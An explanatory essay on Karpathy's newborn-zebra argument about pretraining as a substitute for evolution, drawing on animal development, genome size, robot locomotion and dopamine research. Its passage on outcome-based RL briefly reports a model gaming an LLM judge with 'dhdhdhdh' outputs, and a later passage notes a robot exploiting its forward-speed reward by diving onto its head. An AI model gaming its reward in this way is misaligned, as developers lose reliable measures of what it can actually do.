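# Karpathy's newborn zebra and the claim that pretraining is "crappy evolution"

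## What Karpathy argued and whom he was answering

A zebra foal can stand, run and keep up with its mother very soon after birth. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 blog post, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argued that no animal could learn such a difficult skill from nothing so quickly, so evolution must have built most of it in. He concluded that animals don't prove a machine could learn everything from scratch by trial and error. AI developers need some substitute for what evolution gave the zebra, and Karpathy thinks they have a workable one in training models to imitate internet text, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

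A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it does with an input. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of setting those numbers, developers feed the network a vast collection of documents. The network predicts each next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner acts, receives a reward or doesn't, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing its next action in a given situation. Its prior is whatever it brings to a task before any experience of it. The dispute is mostly about how much of a prior a learner needs and where that prior may come from.

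### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Karpathy was answering Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him, *Richard Sutton*, on 26 September 2025. Sutton argued that an intelligent agent lives in an unending stream of sensation, action and reward, and that intelligence consists in altering its actions to get more reward. In his view, the agent's knowledge is also about this stream, and predicts what will follow from its actions. The agent can check these predictions against what happens, so it can keep learning for as long as it lives. Sutton thinks a language model has none of this. It picks up what a person would say in a given situation, gets no feedback on whether saying it was any good, and does not change when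 the conversation takes an unexpected turn.

Sutton based much of his case on animals. He said psychologists know of basic animal processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He also argued that supervised learning, in which the learner gets the correct output for each example and adjusts towards it, does not happen in nature. Babies, for example, wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone supplying target movements. Patel objected that children go to school, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that no Arctic hunter could reason out how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this account of culture, but described culture and language as a thin layer on top of the learning that humans share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us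 almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the background to this. It argues that general methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning, have eventually beaten systems built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. The lesson is bitter because built-in knowledge helps at first, so researchers grow attached to it, and then more scalable methods overtake them.

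People who build language models often cite the essay as support for their approach, because their models improve with more computation. Sutton, who wrote it, is less sure that it supports them. The models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in human knowledge, and the supply of human text is finite. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called them a positive example of the lesson while the internet allowed them to scale, and a negative one once its limits began to hold them back.

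### Karpathy's reply

Karpathy conceded much of this. He agreed that human choices enter a leading language model at every stage, from the text it imitates to the mixture of RL tasks that engineers tune by hand. He also agreed that animals do no supervised learning in the strict sense. An animal may watch another perform an action, but nobody moves its limbs for it. The nearest case Karpathy could think of was a parent guiding a child's hand with a spoon. But he doubted that there is a single algorithm that could be released into the world and learn everything from experience. He accepted neither of the two proofs usually offered that such an algorithm is possible.

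One is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go without training on human games and beat its predecessor, AlphaGo, which had started from them. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this result felt like a vindication. Karpathy thinks it shows little about the world outside Go, because Go is a simple, closed environment, essentially a harder tic-tac-toe. Its rules never change, a computer can play itself millions of times, and each game ends with a winner. Nobody has said what the equivalent would be for running a household or a company.

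Karpathy's other proof is animals, and his example is a newborn zebra. If a foal began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL policy does, it "wouldn't get very far at all", he wrote. Real foals run, so their brains must start from a powerful initial setting, which evolution produced over many generations and DNA carries. Karpathy calls evolution an "outer loop", a slow process of improvement that shapes a faster learner. He repeated the example to Patel on 17 October in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the foal "a few dozen minutes" in the post but only "a few minutes" on the podcast. This matters because half an hour leaves room for practice that three minutes would not.

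Put together from the post and the podcast, the argument has five premises:

1. A newborn zebra does not learn to run from scratch.
2. Evolution supplied the starting point, and DNA carries it.
3. Much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation (change that comes from the growth of body and brain, with little dependence on practice) or fine-tuning (adjustment of an ability that already exists), and little of it is RL.
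4. AI developers cannot rerun evolution.
5. Imitating internet text gives a model a usable starting point, from which RL can then proceed.

The weaker of the two conclusions about animals that follow from this is that they do not show that RL from a blank slate works. It depends only on the claims about the foal and its DNA. If an animal's abilities come from both evolution and its lifetime, nobody can credit them to the lifetime alone. A machine might still manage without evolution's head start, though Karpathy said he was not sure such an algorithm exists and that finding one would be a huge breakthrough. Animals might also learn by RL throughout their lives, once evolution has equipped them to do so. And the foal's running does not settle how animals acquire everything else they know. A squirrel may inherit its way of climbing, but it has to learn where this autumn's nuts are, and Sutton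 mostly has that kind of knowledge in mind.

The strong conclusion is that animals and humans hardly use RL. On the podcast Karpathy said there is very little of it in animals, and that people use it mainly for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly for solving problems. The zebra barely supports this. Running is a motor skill, so the example counts against RL in the area where Karpathy says people mainly use it, and tells us nothing about how anyone solves a problem. The post's appendix is also at odds with the conclusion. In it, Karpathy looks for the machine equivalent of how humans learn, and settles on a model that gets a maths problem together with a worked human solution and earns a reward for the right answer. He notes that this is RL. Sixteen days later he told Patel that humans "don't really use RL, roughly speaking". This claim is best read as a hunch,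 since he hedged it and added that researchers might well use RL for problem solving anyway.

### The cold start problem

The rest of Karpathy's argument is practical and depends on what he calls the cold start problem. A learner that starts by acting at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

An invented example shows how severe this can be. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, with 20 options at each step and a reward only at the end. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of getting all ten right is p^10. A learner that picks at random has p = 1/20, so it succeeds about once in 10^13 tries. At a million tries a second, it would wait nearly four months, on average, for its first reward. A learner with a prior that makes each step right 70% of the time succeeds about 3 times in 100. That is still a low rate, but a few hundred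 tries yield several successes, which is enough for RL to start making the steps in them more likely. If that raises the chance per step to 80%, the success rate rises to about 11 in 100.

By the same arithmetic, if the learner got a reward for each correct step and could keep the steps it had already found, random choice would need about 20 tries a step and 200 for the whole task. The difficulty therefore comes from sparse rewards as much as from the blank slate, and Sutton's framework has ways to address sparse rewards. As Karpathy summarises it, the agent also gets internal rewards for curiosity, fun and the quality of its predictions, which do not depend on a distant success. For goals that are years away, such as building a company, Sutton points to temporal difference learning, in which the learner revises its estimate of the eventual reward as it goes along. Karpathy did not find that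 particularly compelling, and suspects that people who pursue such goals are doing something other than RL.

Karpathy had run into this problem himself. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The agent pressed keys and clicked, but the rewards were too sparse and the work failed. He told Patel that "you're going to burn a forest computing" and never get anything working. Developers now train agents to use computers by starting from a pretrained language model, which is decent evidence that pretraining helps. It is weaker evidence that pretraining was necessary, because networks, computing power and training methods also changed in the years between.

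Learning from a blank slate does work in some settings. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network from scratch on a game of crafting and dungeon fighting, and it reached 71% of the highest possible score. Training took 20 billion steps, which is feasible in a simulator. A foal making ten movements a second would need about 63 years to take that many.

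Patel had put the cold start argument to Sutton in September, before Karpathy wrote the post. He argued that imitation gives a model a prior, that the prior lets it get some answers right, and that the model can then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this, saying that a prior has to be an initial belief about something, and that in imitating text there is no right thing to say and so no truth for the belief to be about. This is a serious objection if pretraining is considered alone. It has less force once an RL stage follows, because the model's habits can then earn or fail to earn a reward, and the cold start argument does not require those habits to count as knowledge.

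Sutton is also less opposed to priors than he first sounds. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and have been enemies only in practice, because people attached to the knowledge they had wanted it to win. He expects the makers of future robots to copy one that has already learned, and the copy to continue from there, so it would inherit a head start much as the zebra does. The remaining dispute is over whether a good head start can come from human writing or only from an agent's own experience, and whether the weights may stop changing once the system is in use, as they do in today's language models.

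### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy calls the things that pretraining produces "ghosts". They are imperfect replicas of people, a statistical distillation of what humanity has written, with some further training on top. Animals come from evolution and live in bodies, whereas ghosts are entirely digital and come from imitation. Karpathy pictures the two starting at different points in a space of possible minds. Developers might make ghosts more like animals through further training, and he would like them to try, borrowing curiosity, play and culture. Or the two might drift further apart, and ghosts might still change the world without becoming like animals. In that case, he suggests, ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

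Karpathy flatly ruled out that the foal starts from a blank slate, writing that there is "no way in my mind". But he expressed "double digit percent uncertainty" about two broader opinions, that AI can still borrow important ideas from animals and that the bitter lesson is right as an ideal to pursue, though perhaps never to reach. He also cheered on those who disagree.

Karpathy has since changed his emphasis without retracting anything. *The space of minds* (Karpathy, 29 November 2025) leaves out the zebra and explains the contrast between animals and language models by the pressures that shape them. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, which favours all-round ability. A language model is trained to imitate text, then rewarded on selected tasks, then judged by whether users approve of it, and it ends up brilliant at some things and poor at others. Karpathy calls this "commercial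 evolution", so he now compares evolution to the market's selection of models as well as to their pretraining. In December, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) put RL with automatically checkable rewards first among the year's paradigm changes. This fits the zebra argument, which holds that the prior should come first and RL after it.

Karpathy spoke about ghosts again at an investors' event in April 2026. He published a transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), but an AI model had tidied it up, so the quotes may not be his exact words. He still described pretraining as the substrate, with RL "bolted on top". When asked what the framing changes for people who build with these systems, he called it "a little philosophical" and did not claim that it had direct practical power. He said it was useful because it makes people suspicious of the system in front of them,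 so that they find out by trial what it can do.

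## How a newborn zebra comes to walk

Observers have timed only a few newborn zebras. Costelloe (2012), in *Perinatal behavior of a wild Grevy's zebra (Equus grevyi) mare and foal*, described one foal that first tried to stand within 5 minutes of birth, stood at about 10 minutes and walked steadily within 40. For the more common plains zebra, the wildlife site Mpala Live lists standing at 11 minutes, first steps at 19, proper walking at 34 and cantering at 45. A guide by the SF Zoo Docents has nearly the same numbers and adds that the foal first suckles at 67 minutes. The two lists are so similar that they probably come from the same observation, so the evidence may cover only a couple of foals.

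Still, the timings agree well enough to show that the "few dozen minutes" in Karpathy's blog post is right. The "few minutes" he gave on the podcast is too short, because a foal is still on the ground trying to get up at that point.

With the correction, a foal has about 40 minutes to practice between the first attempt to stand and the canter. That is enough time for some adjustment. But a foal would need decades of movement to match the Craftax network, and if that is even a rough guide, 40 minutes is far too little to learn from nothing, so Karpathy's first premise still holds.

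### Why birth is the wrong starting line

A zebra foal can canter less than an hour after birth, but it has already been developing in the womb for about a year. In *The Social Organisation and Population Ecology of the Plains Zebra (Equus quagga)*, Klingel (1969) put gestation at about 12 months and reported that the shortest gap between births to the same wild mare was 378 days.

Biologists call a species precocial if its young can stand and move about on their own soon after birth, and altricial if they can't, or can only do so in a rudimentary way. Zebras, pigs and wildebeest are precocial, while rats, cats and humans are altricial. In *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans*, Garwicz and colleagues (2009) compared the time from conception to walking in 24 species from 11 orders of mammals. Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variance between species, and a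 yes-or-no measure of limb anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. Humans walk about when the model predicts for an animal with such a large brain. Horses fit too, because of their long gestation, as PhysOrg's *Why newborn babies can't walk* (2009) noted. These results are a good reason not to conclude that precocial animals inherit their walking and altricial animals learn it.

How much longer a child takes to walk than a foal depends greatly on whether we count from birth or from conception. A child who walks at one year takes about 17,000 times as long from birth as a foal that walks at half an hour. From conception, the child takes about 21 months and the foal a little over 12, so the child takes less than twice as long.

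Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, explain how hoofed animals can walk soon after birth. They draw on a model of 271 events in early brain development, such as the production of a particular type of neuron, across 18 mammals. The events happen in nearly the same order in every species, though they take about 30 days in a mouse and about 1,000 in a human. Birth can fall almost anywhere in the sequence. Large precocial animals such as sheep and elk evolved longer pregnancies, rather than faster-developing brains or walking circuits that mature ahead of the rest. A guinea pig's small brain needs less time to develop than its body, and it starts developing later instead of using the spare weeks in the womb for fine-tuning.

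This is good evidence for Karpathy's view that much of what looks like learning is maturation. Before walking, a child has spent a year kicking and has usually crawled, while a foal has had half an hour on its feet, yet both fit the same model. Practice after birth therefore explains little of why some species start walking later than others. It may still affect how well an animal walks, or whether one child starts before another.

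Comparing species makes it hard to isolate what controls motor development, because precocial and altricial animals differ in many other ways. Schapker, Mossor and German make this point in *Evaluating The Precocial-altricial Axis of Motor Skill at Birth* and propose studying pigs born early instead. Genetic studies also allow comparisons within one species. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* covered more than 70,000 infants and linked the age at which they started walking to genes involved in producing neurons. Those genes are especially active in the brain 19 to 24 weeks after conception.

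### The stepping circuit

Much of what matures is in the spinal cord, which contains central pattern generators, nerve circuits that produce a rhythm such as stepping without rhythmic input. In the simplest textbook version, the brain sends a steady signal to start walking. For each leg, the signal excites one group of neurons that bends the limb and another that straightens it, and each group inhibits the other. Whichever group fires slightly harder suppresses the other and moves the leg. As its firing fades, the other group becomes active and moves the leg the other way. The two keep alternating for as long as the signal lasts. Connections between the legs ensure that one leg of a pair swings while the other bears weight, and feedback from muscles and skin adjusts the timing on rough ground. The brain sets the pace and direction but does not have to time every muscle.

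The best evidence for such circuits comes from animals whose brains can no longer send signals to them. *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*, a study that also reviews the animal work, describes kittens whose spinal cords researchers had cut at chest level 6 to 17 days after birth, weeks before kittens normally walk. The kittens could still walk, trot and gallop. Rat pups don't walk on their own until about 14 days old, but they can already make alternating steps in the air at 5 days and galloping movements at 10.

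Human newborns have the rhythm as well. If an adult holds them upright with their feet touching a surface, they step. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* notes that premature babies do this too, as do babies born without most of the brain, so the spinal cord and brainstem must produce most of the stepping. It also summarises a study by Dominici and colleagues (2011), who recorded the electrical activity of leg muscles during stepping and broke it down into a few basic patterns. Newborns had two, one that supports the body and one that swings the leg. Toddlers taking their first independent steps had kept both and added two more, timed to the foot's landing and lifting off. Newborn rats have the same two patterns as newborn humans. According to Science News' *Two feet or four, software is the same*, the researchers think that legged vertebrates may all use a similar spinal system, however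 differently they walk.

A baby lacks mostly strength and balance, which *Development of Locomotor-Related Movements in Early Infancy* lists as requirements for walking. The stepping even seems to vanish in the first two months. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* attributes this to fat, which makes the legs too heavy to lift, and the steps return when water supports some of their weight.

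Babies also experiment with the patterns they have. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* followed 18 infants from about four days old until they began to walk at around 14 months. The newborns had the fewest basic patterns but varied their use of them the most from one movement to the next, which the study interprets as exploration. Experimenting with existing patterns is a possibility between the two Karpathy contrasts, a foal that twitches its muscles at random and one that has running built in. A learner that varies two ready-made patterns has far fewer options to search than one that controls every muscle separately, so it can learn quickly by trial and error.

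### What changes in the first hours

In *How innate is locomotion in precocial animals?*, Vanden Hole, Goyens and colleagues measured how complete the pattern is at birth in the pig, another precocial animal. They filmed 14 healthy piglets from seven litters walking along a 1.5-metre corridor at ten ages from birth to 96 hours. They calculated speed, stride and the timing of each leg from the footfalls, then corrected for leg length, because a taller animal takes longer strides without being any better at walking.

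Coordination between the piglets' legs did not change measurably from birth. The left and right legs of each pair already moved about half a cycle apart, as in a normal walk. Control of individual legs did change. Newborn piglets walked at half their day-four speed, corrected for leg length, and left each foot on the ground for too long, but these measures settled within 4 hours. The gait was also lopsided at first. On a scale where zero is perfect symmetry, the difference between left and right in the time a foot spent on the ground averaged 71% at birth and 12% at 96 hours, and most such measures were stable by 8 hours. Vanden Hole and colleagues concluded that coordinated movement in pigs is "not entirely innate", and that the nerves and muscles mature very quickly after birth.

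Growth can't explain much of this, because the piglets gained almost no weight in the first 28 hours. Practice might, since an eight-hour-old piglet has been walking for most of those eight hours. The study had no group that was kept off its feet, so it could not separate practice from maturation. With 14 animals and a wide spread, the finding of no significant change in coordination between the legs rules out a large change but not a small one.

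So Karpathy's phrase on the podcast, "baked in", is too strong for pigs and probably for zebras. His other idea, fine-tuning, fits piglets well. "Baked in" comes closer to describing chicks. *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* reports that they can run almost as well as adults from the start.

### Practice before birth

Even chicks make repetitive leg movements inside the egg, according to Vassar College's *Chicks use sensation of leg muscles to practice walking*. A review by Lacquaniti (2012) reports that in the final week before hatching, the muscle activity behind these movements resembles that of a hatchling's walk. In mature walking, though, the bursts of muscle activity get longer as the steps get slower, which doesn't happen in the embryo.

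Human fetuses begin to move 7 to 8 weeks into pregnancy, counted from the mother's last period. Isolated limb movements and sleep twitches follow by 9 to 12 weeks. *Neurodevelopmental trajectories from birth to childhood and their impairments* explains that sensory feedback from each movement helps to refine the circuits that produced the movement. Similarly, in mice, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and help to organise the connections between eye and brain.

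In this kind of practice, genes build a limb and a circuit that moves it, and the movement then supplies information about the limb's actual length and weight. This fits neither side of the usual argument, because the fetus has no experience of the outside world, but its genes haven't specified the finished wiring either. A foal presumably gets months of this practice in the womb, but it is harder to say how much the foal needs it. The embryo's movements may resemble walking because the same circuit produces both, and only experiments that prevent the movements can show whether later walking depends on them.

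### Which zebra to follow

Karpathy told Patel that the newborn zebra is soon "following its mother". To do that, the foal has to know which zebra is its mother, as well as be able to run. It can't inherit this knowledge, because every zebra has its own stripe pattern, which Klingel compared to a fingerprint. A foal could inherit a tendency to follow some large animal nearby, but it has to learn which one.

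A newborn zebra seems to learn quickly. According to the Grevy's Zebra Trust's *About Grevy's Zebra*, foals begin life by learning to tell their mother apart and generally follow her within a few hours of birth. The mare spends a few days alone with her foal before joining other mothers. San Diego Zoo calls the process imprinting, a rapid form of learning early in life, and says the foal memorises its mother's stripes just after birth. A zoo fact sheet from the City of Idaho Falls adds that plains zebra mares guard their foals closely for the first few weeks so that the foals don't imprint on another animal, or even on a large object.

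None of these sources describes an experiment, and the role of stripes in particular is uncertain. Mpala Live's *Social Structure* describes lost foals going from group to group and touching noses with each zebra until they find their mother, which suggests that smell or another close-range cue also matters.

The field studies offer better evidence on how young zebras follow their mothers. *Social Behaviour of African Equidae* (Klingel, 1972) reports that in plains and mountain zebras, a mare's young walk behind her in order from youngest to oldest. When zebras sedated by Klingel's team became separated from their families, mares and foals searched for each other.

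Goslings are the classic example of imprinting. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, hatched some himself, and they followed him as they would have followed a goose. They had inherited the tendency to follow a parent, but learned whom to follow in their first hours of life. If zebras work the same way, the newborn in Karpathy's example mostly inherits its ability to walk but can't inherit the knowledge of which zebra is its mother.

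### What fits in a genome

Karpathy's second premise is that DNA carries the starting point. On the podcast, he first said that evolution must have "some way of encoding the weights of our neural nets in ATCGs", the four letters of DNA. Patel objected that human DNA holds only three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection between neurons in the brain.

Patel's figure is too high, which makes the objection stronger. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has very roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so specifying a target for every synapse takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

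This calculation assumes that any neuron might connect to any other, but real neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. Even if each neuron had only 10,000 candidates, every synapse would still need about 13 bits, and the total would be over 200,000 times too large to fit in the genome. A zebra's brain is smaller than a human's and its genome is about the same size, so the gap would be narrower but still huge.

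Karpathy immediately conceded the point to Patel. He agreed that the weights "are not stored in ATCGs" and spoke of a "miraculous compression", in which DNA encodes learning algorithms that do some of the work during life. This revises the premise but doesn't refute it, because a genome can encode rules for growing a circuit.

A made-up example shows how much space rules can save in the genome. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome specifies how readily each type connects to each other type. At 8 bits for each of the million pairs, the table takes 8 million bits, about 0.1% of the human genome, and it stays the same size if the brain has ten times as many neurons of the same types. This kind of rule suits a stepping circuit well, because the circuit depends on which types of neuron excite or inhibit which others, and every leg can use much the same plan.

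The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the general argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that many animals are competent so soon after birth that most of their behaviour must come from innate wiring, not from clever learning during life. A mammal's genome is too small to list all that wiring, so the wiring has to pass through what he called a "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* doesn't face this limit, because its 302 neurons have only about 7,000 connections, which take some 58,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. Zador thinks the bottleneck may help mammals, because a genome with little room favours simple rules that work in many situations over wiring that suits only one.

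Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). In their method, a large network performs a task, such as recognising images, and a much smaller one serves as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The large network trains on the task, the small one learns to approximate the resulting weights, and the next large network starts from the weights the small one generates. This compressed the weights by several orders of magnitude, and the new network could perform almost as well before any training as a fully trained one. When the original task was harder, starting from the compressed weights also made related tasks easier to learn.

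The experiment shows that a set of rules much smaller than a network can give the network real ability at "birth". It doesn't show that animal genomes work this way, and recognising images is very different from running. There is also a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude in the calculation for humans, but rules in the genome don't have to close it alone. A developing animal's own movements, and later its experience, can determine many of the details that the genome doesn't specify.

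## Whether animals learn by reinforcement

Once an animal is moving, it can learn from the results of its movements. Karpathy's third premise is that little of this learning is RL. Whether he is right depends on what RL means, and he and Sutton use the term differently.

Sutton defines RL as the problem of getting more reward from experience, by whatever method works. When Patel asked what the reward would be, Sutton said that an animal's reward is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, and that understanding its environment better should probably count too. This definition of RL doesn't require the agent to start from nothing or to learn from reward alone. Sutton's standard agent also learns a model of the world from everything it senses.

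The foal that twitches at random is an example of RL from scratch, a narrower form that runs into the cold start problem. AI companies train language models with another narrow form, which we can call outcome-based RL. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes everything in the successful attempts more likely. Sutton defends RL in the broad sense, while Karpathy mostly criticizes RL from scratch and outcome-based RL, so both could be right about animals.

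### Rewarding a whole attempt at once

Karpathy used a maths problem to explain his complaint about outcome-based RL to Patel. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts and three reach the correct answer. Training then reinforces every step in those three, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields a single number, which the algorithm spreads over the whole attempt.

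Karpathy objects that the method is noisy, but the noise averages out over many attempts. Suppose half of the hundred attempts include a particular wrong turn, which cuts the chance of success from 4% to 2%. On average, one success will include the wrong turn and two will avoid it, so training pushes the model in the right direction. With so few successes, though, there is nearly a one in five chance that more will include the wrong turn than avoid it. Over 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and a reversal is almost impossible. So outcome-based RL can work, but it needs far more attempts than a person would make.

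After solving a hard problem, people seem instead to review the solution and pick out which parts went well and which wasted time. Karpathy said in October 2025 that language models had no equivalent of this review, although he had seen papers that attempted one.

Rewarding each step separately would help, but it is hard to automate. A program can check a final answer by comparing it with the correct one, but a partial solution has to be judged. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce bad answers that it scores highly. Karpathy recalled a case in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was not in the judge's training data and which the judge rated as certainly correct.

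Temporal difference learning doesn't need a judge, because the learner keeps its own estimate of how things will turn out. In Sutton's example of chess, if taking a piece raises a player's estimated chance of winning from, for example, 50% to 60%, that rise immediately reinforces the move. According to Sutton, AlphaGo waited for the final result of each game, while AlphaZero used temporal difference learning. Karpathy's complaint is a good objection to a particular method, but we can't infer from it whether animals learn from reward.

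The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the appendix to Karpathy's post. There he gives a worked-solution example as the equivalent of human learning, and that example also has a single reward for the final answer. Perhaps he thinks the worked solution makes the difference, since a person who has one needs far fewer attempts.

### Robots that started at random

Karpathy's remark that a randomly twitching foal "wouldn't get very far at all" is easier to test, because roboticists have tried more or less that. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) put an untrained network in control of a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. For the first minute, the robot moved its joints at random. After that, the network chose a movement 20 times a second and learned from the results. The robot mostly shuffled backwards at first. It was inching forwards after 5 minutes and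 taking large, unstable steps after 10, and by 15 it could walk without losing its balance. All four runs on a flat floor succeeded within 20 minutes, and the robot also learned to cross a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

This took about 20,000 movements, a million times fewer than the Craftax network needed. Craftax is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to learn to walk, and a foal's short practice doesn't by itself rule out learning from scratch. Better evidence for Karpathy's first premise is that newborn piglets already coordinate their legs and a kitten's spinal cord can produce a walk without the brain.

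The robot also had a lot of help. Smith and colleagues confined each joint to a small range around a standing posture, and in simulation the robot made no progress without this limit. They chose the posture, then switched to another for the real robot because it led to fewer failures. They wrote a reward for moving forwards at a target speed, and had to correct it after the robot began diving onto its head, which counted as fast forward movement. The indoor floor was foam, and when the robot tipped over, a separate policy from earlier work got it back on its feet.

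In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), the same type of robot had less help. It started on its back, and no separate policy ever turned it upright. It learned to roll over within 5 minutes, to stand about 20 minutes later and to walk after about an hour. Its network learned a model that predicted the result of each action and was trained on the model's predictions, which reduced the trial and error needed on the real robot. With a standard RL algorithm that had no such model, the robot rolled off its back but never stood up.

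Even so, Wu and colleagues used the reward to specify what standing looks like and the order in which the robot should learn it. The reward had separate parts for being upright, for the angles of the hips, shoulders and knees, and for forward speed. Each part counted only after the robot had largely achieved the ones before it.

Morti, a Labrador-sized robot, is more like a newborn piglet because it had a rhythm from the start. In *Learning plastic matching of robot dynamics in closed-loop central pattern generators*, Ruppert and Badri-Spröwitz (2022) gave it a simulated central pattern generator and reflexes, so it could stumble along before learning anything. An algorithm then compared when each foot touched the ground with when the generator predicted it would, and adjusted how far and how fast the legs swung and how long each foot stayed down. Morti learned to walk within an hour, and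 its energy efficiency improved by 42%, although the algorithm wasn't designed to save energy. Cyber Valley's *Robot dog learns to walk in one hour* says the learning took place on the robot itself, but *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators* (2024) says the hour was in simulation.

Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) cut the time further in *Gait in Eight*, training a four-legged robot with about 8 minutes of movement. The whole session took 25 minutes, partly because people had to set the robot upright after its 15 falls and turn it round at the edge of the training area. The robot reached 0.85 metres per second, a slow human walking pace.

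Bohlinger and colleagues also tried a version with a built-in trotting rhythm, which the network could adjust. On the same office floor, this version was slower, at 0.3 metres per second, and fell 38 times, often because it set off the robot's safety limits. But on the harder task of moving in any direction on command, only the version with the rhythm learned to move, while the other stood still. Ten simulated runs of each version gave a similar result, although the one without the rhythm could learn the task in simulation if it began with easy directions and added harder ones gradually.

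Two-legged robots fall more easily, and few researchers have trained them from scratch outside simulation. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues attached a humanoid about half a metre tall by ropes to a robot arm, which held it up, gradually reduced its support and lifted it after failures. Even with this help, the humanoid only improved a walk it had learned in simulation, doubling its speed in 20 minutes of real training. The skill it learned from scratch was swinging back and forth on the ropes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) shows that a humanoid can learn to walk in 15 minutes if many simulated copies practise at once, which a foal cannot do because it has only one body.

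*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training sessions on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The sessions started from policies already trained in simulation, because learning from scratch on a real machine is likely to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". Ordinary RL could destroy this head start. A real robot behaves a little differently from a simulated one, so the network's estimates of which actions are good become less accurate. The robot then acts on these estimates and ends up in situations where they are even worse. Keeping the simulated experience in the training data helped to prevent this, as did changing the policy more slowly. An animal that inherits a useful gait presumably needs similar protection, or early learning could make it walk worse.

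A learner that starts at random can get quite far, given a suitable body, a reward for walking and a safe place to fall, so Karpathy's remark is wrong if taken literally. But *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) notes that efficient training on physical robots typically relies on strong built-in controls that keep the robot stable while it explores. A foal could get such controls only from evolution, along with whatever makes standing and walking rewarding. It also has far more muscles to coordinate than the robot has joints, no one picks it up when it falls, and predators make 15 falls dangerous. The robot results support Karpathy's broader point that something useful has to be in place before trial and error begins, though it needn't be a finished ability to run.

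### Dopamine and prediction error

Animals learn from reward in Sutton's broad sense. In conditioning experiments, a dog comes to expect food after a bell, and a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it brings food. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that an action that leads to reward becomes more likely. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that model-free RL is an influential modern version of this law. In model-free RL, the learner estimates the average reward for each action from experience and favours the actions with the highest estimates.

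The brain also has a signal much like the one that drives many RL algorithms. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that certain dopamine-releasing neurons signal a reward prediction error, the reward an animal gets minus the reward it expected.

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, expects 0 at first, and corrects its expectation by half of each error. The errors on the first three trials are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the expectation rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. After ten trials the expectation is almost 1 and the error is almost 0. If the monkey then gets no juice, the error is about −1.

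The neurons behaved much like this. They fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly, hardly reacted once the monkey had learned to expect it, and fired less than usual when expected juice didn't come. If a light reliably came before the juice, the burst moved to the light, now the first sign of juice. Temporal difference learning produces the same shift because it also treats a sudden rise in expected reward as an error.

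Recent experiments have challenged this theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. By that rule, mice would learn as much in an hour from six rewards ten minutes apart as from 60 rewards one minute apart. The theory in its usual form predicts that they would learn more from the 60, because an animal learns a little more with each pairing of a cue and a reward.

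The study explains this with a theory in which animals learn by looking back. In this theory, as *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes it, an animal that gets a reward searches its memory for possible causes, and compares how strongly it remembers a cue at that moment with how strongly it remembers the cue in general. The theory is still disputed. Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to test it against forward-looking prediction, and concluded in favor of prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature, because an animal may treat different cues as alike if they lead to the same reward.

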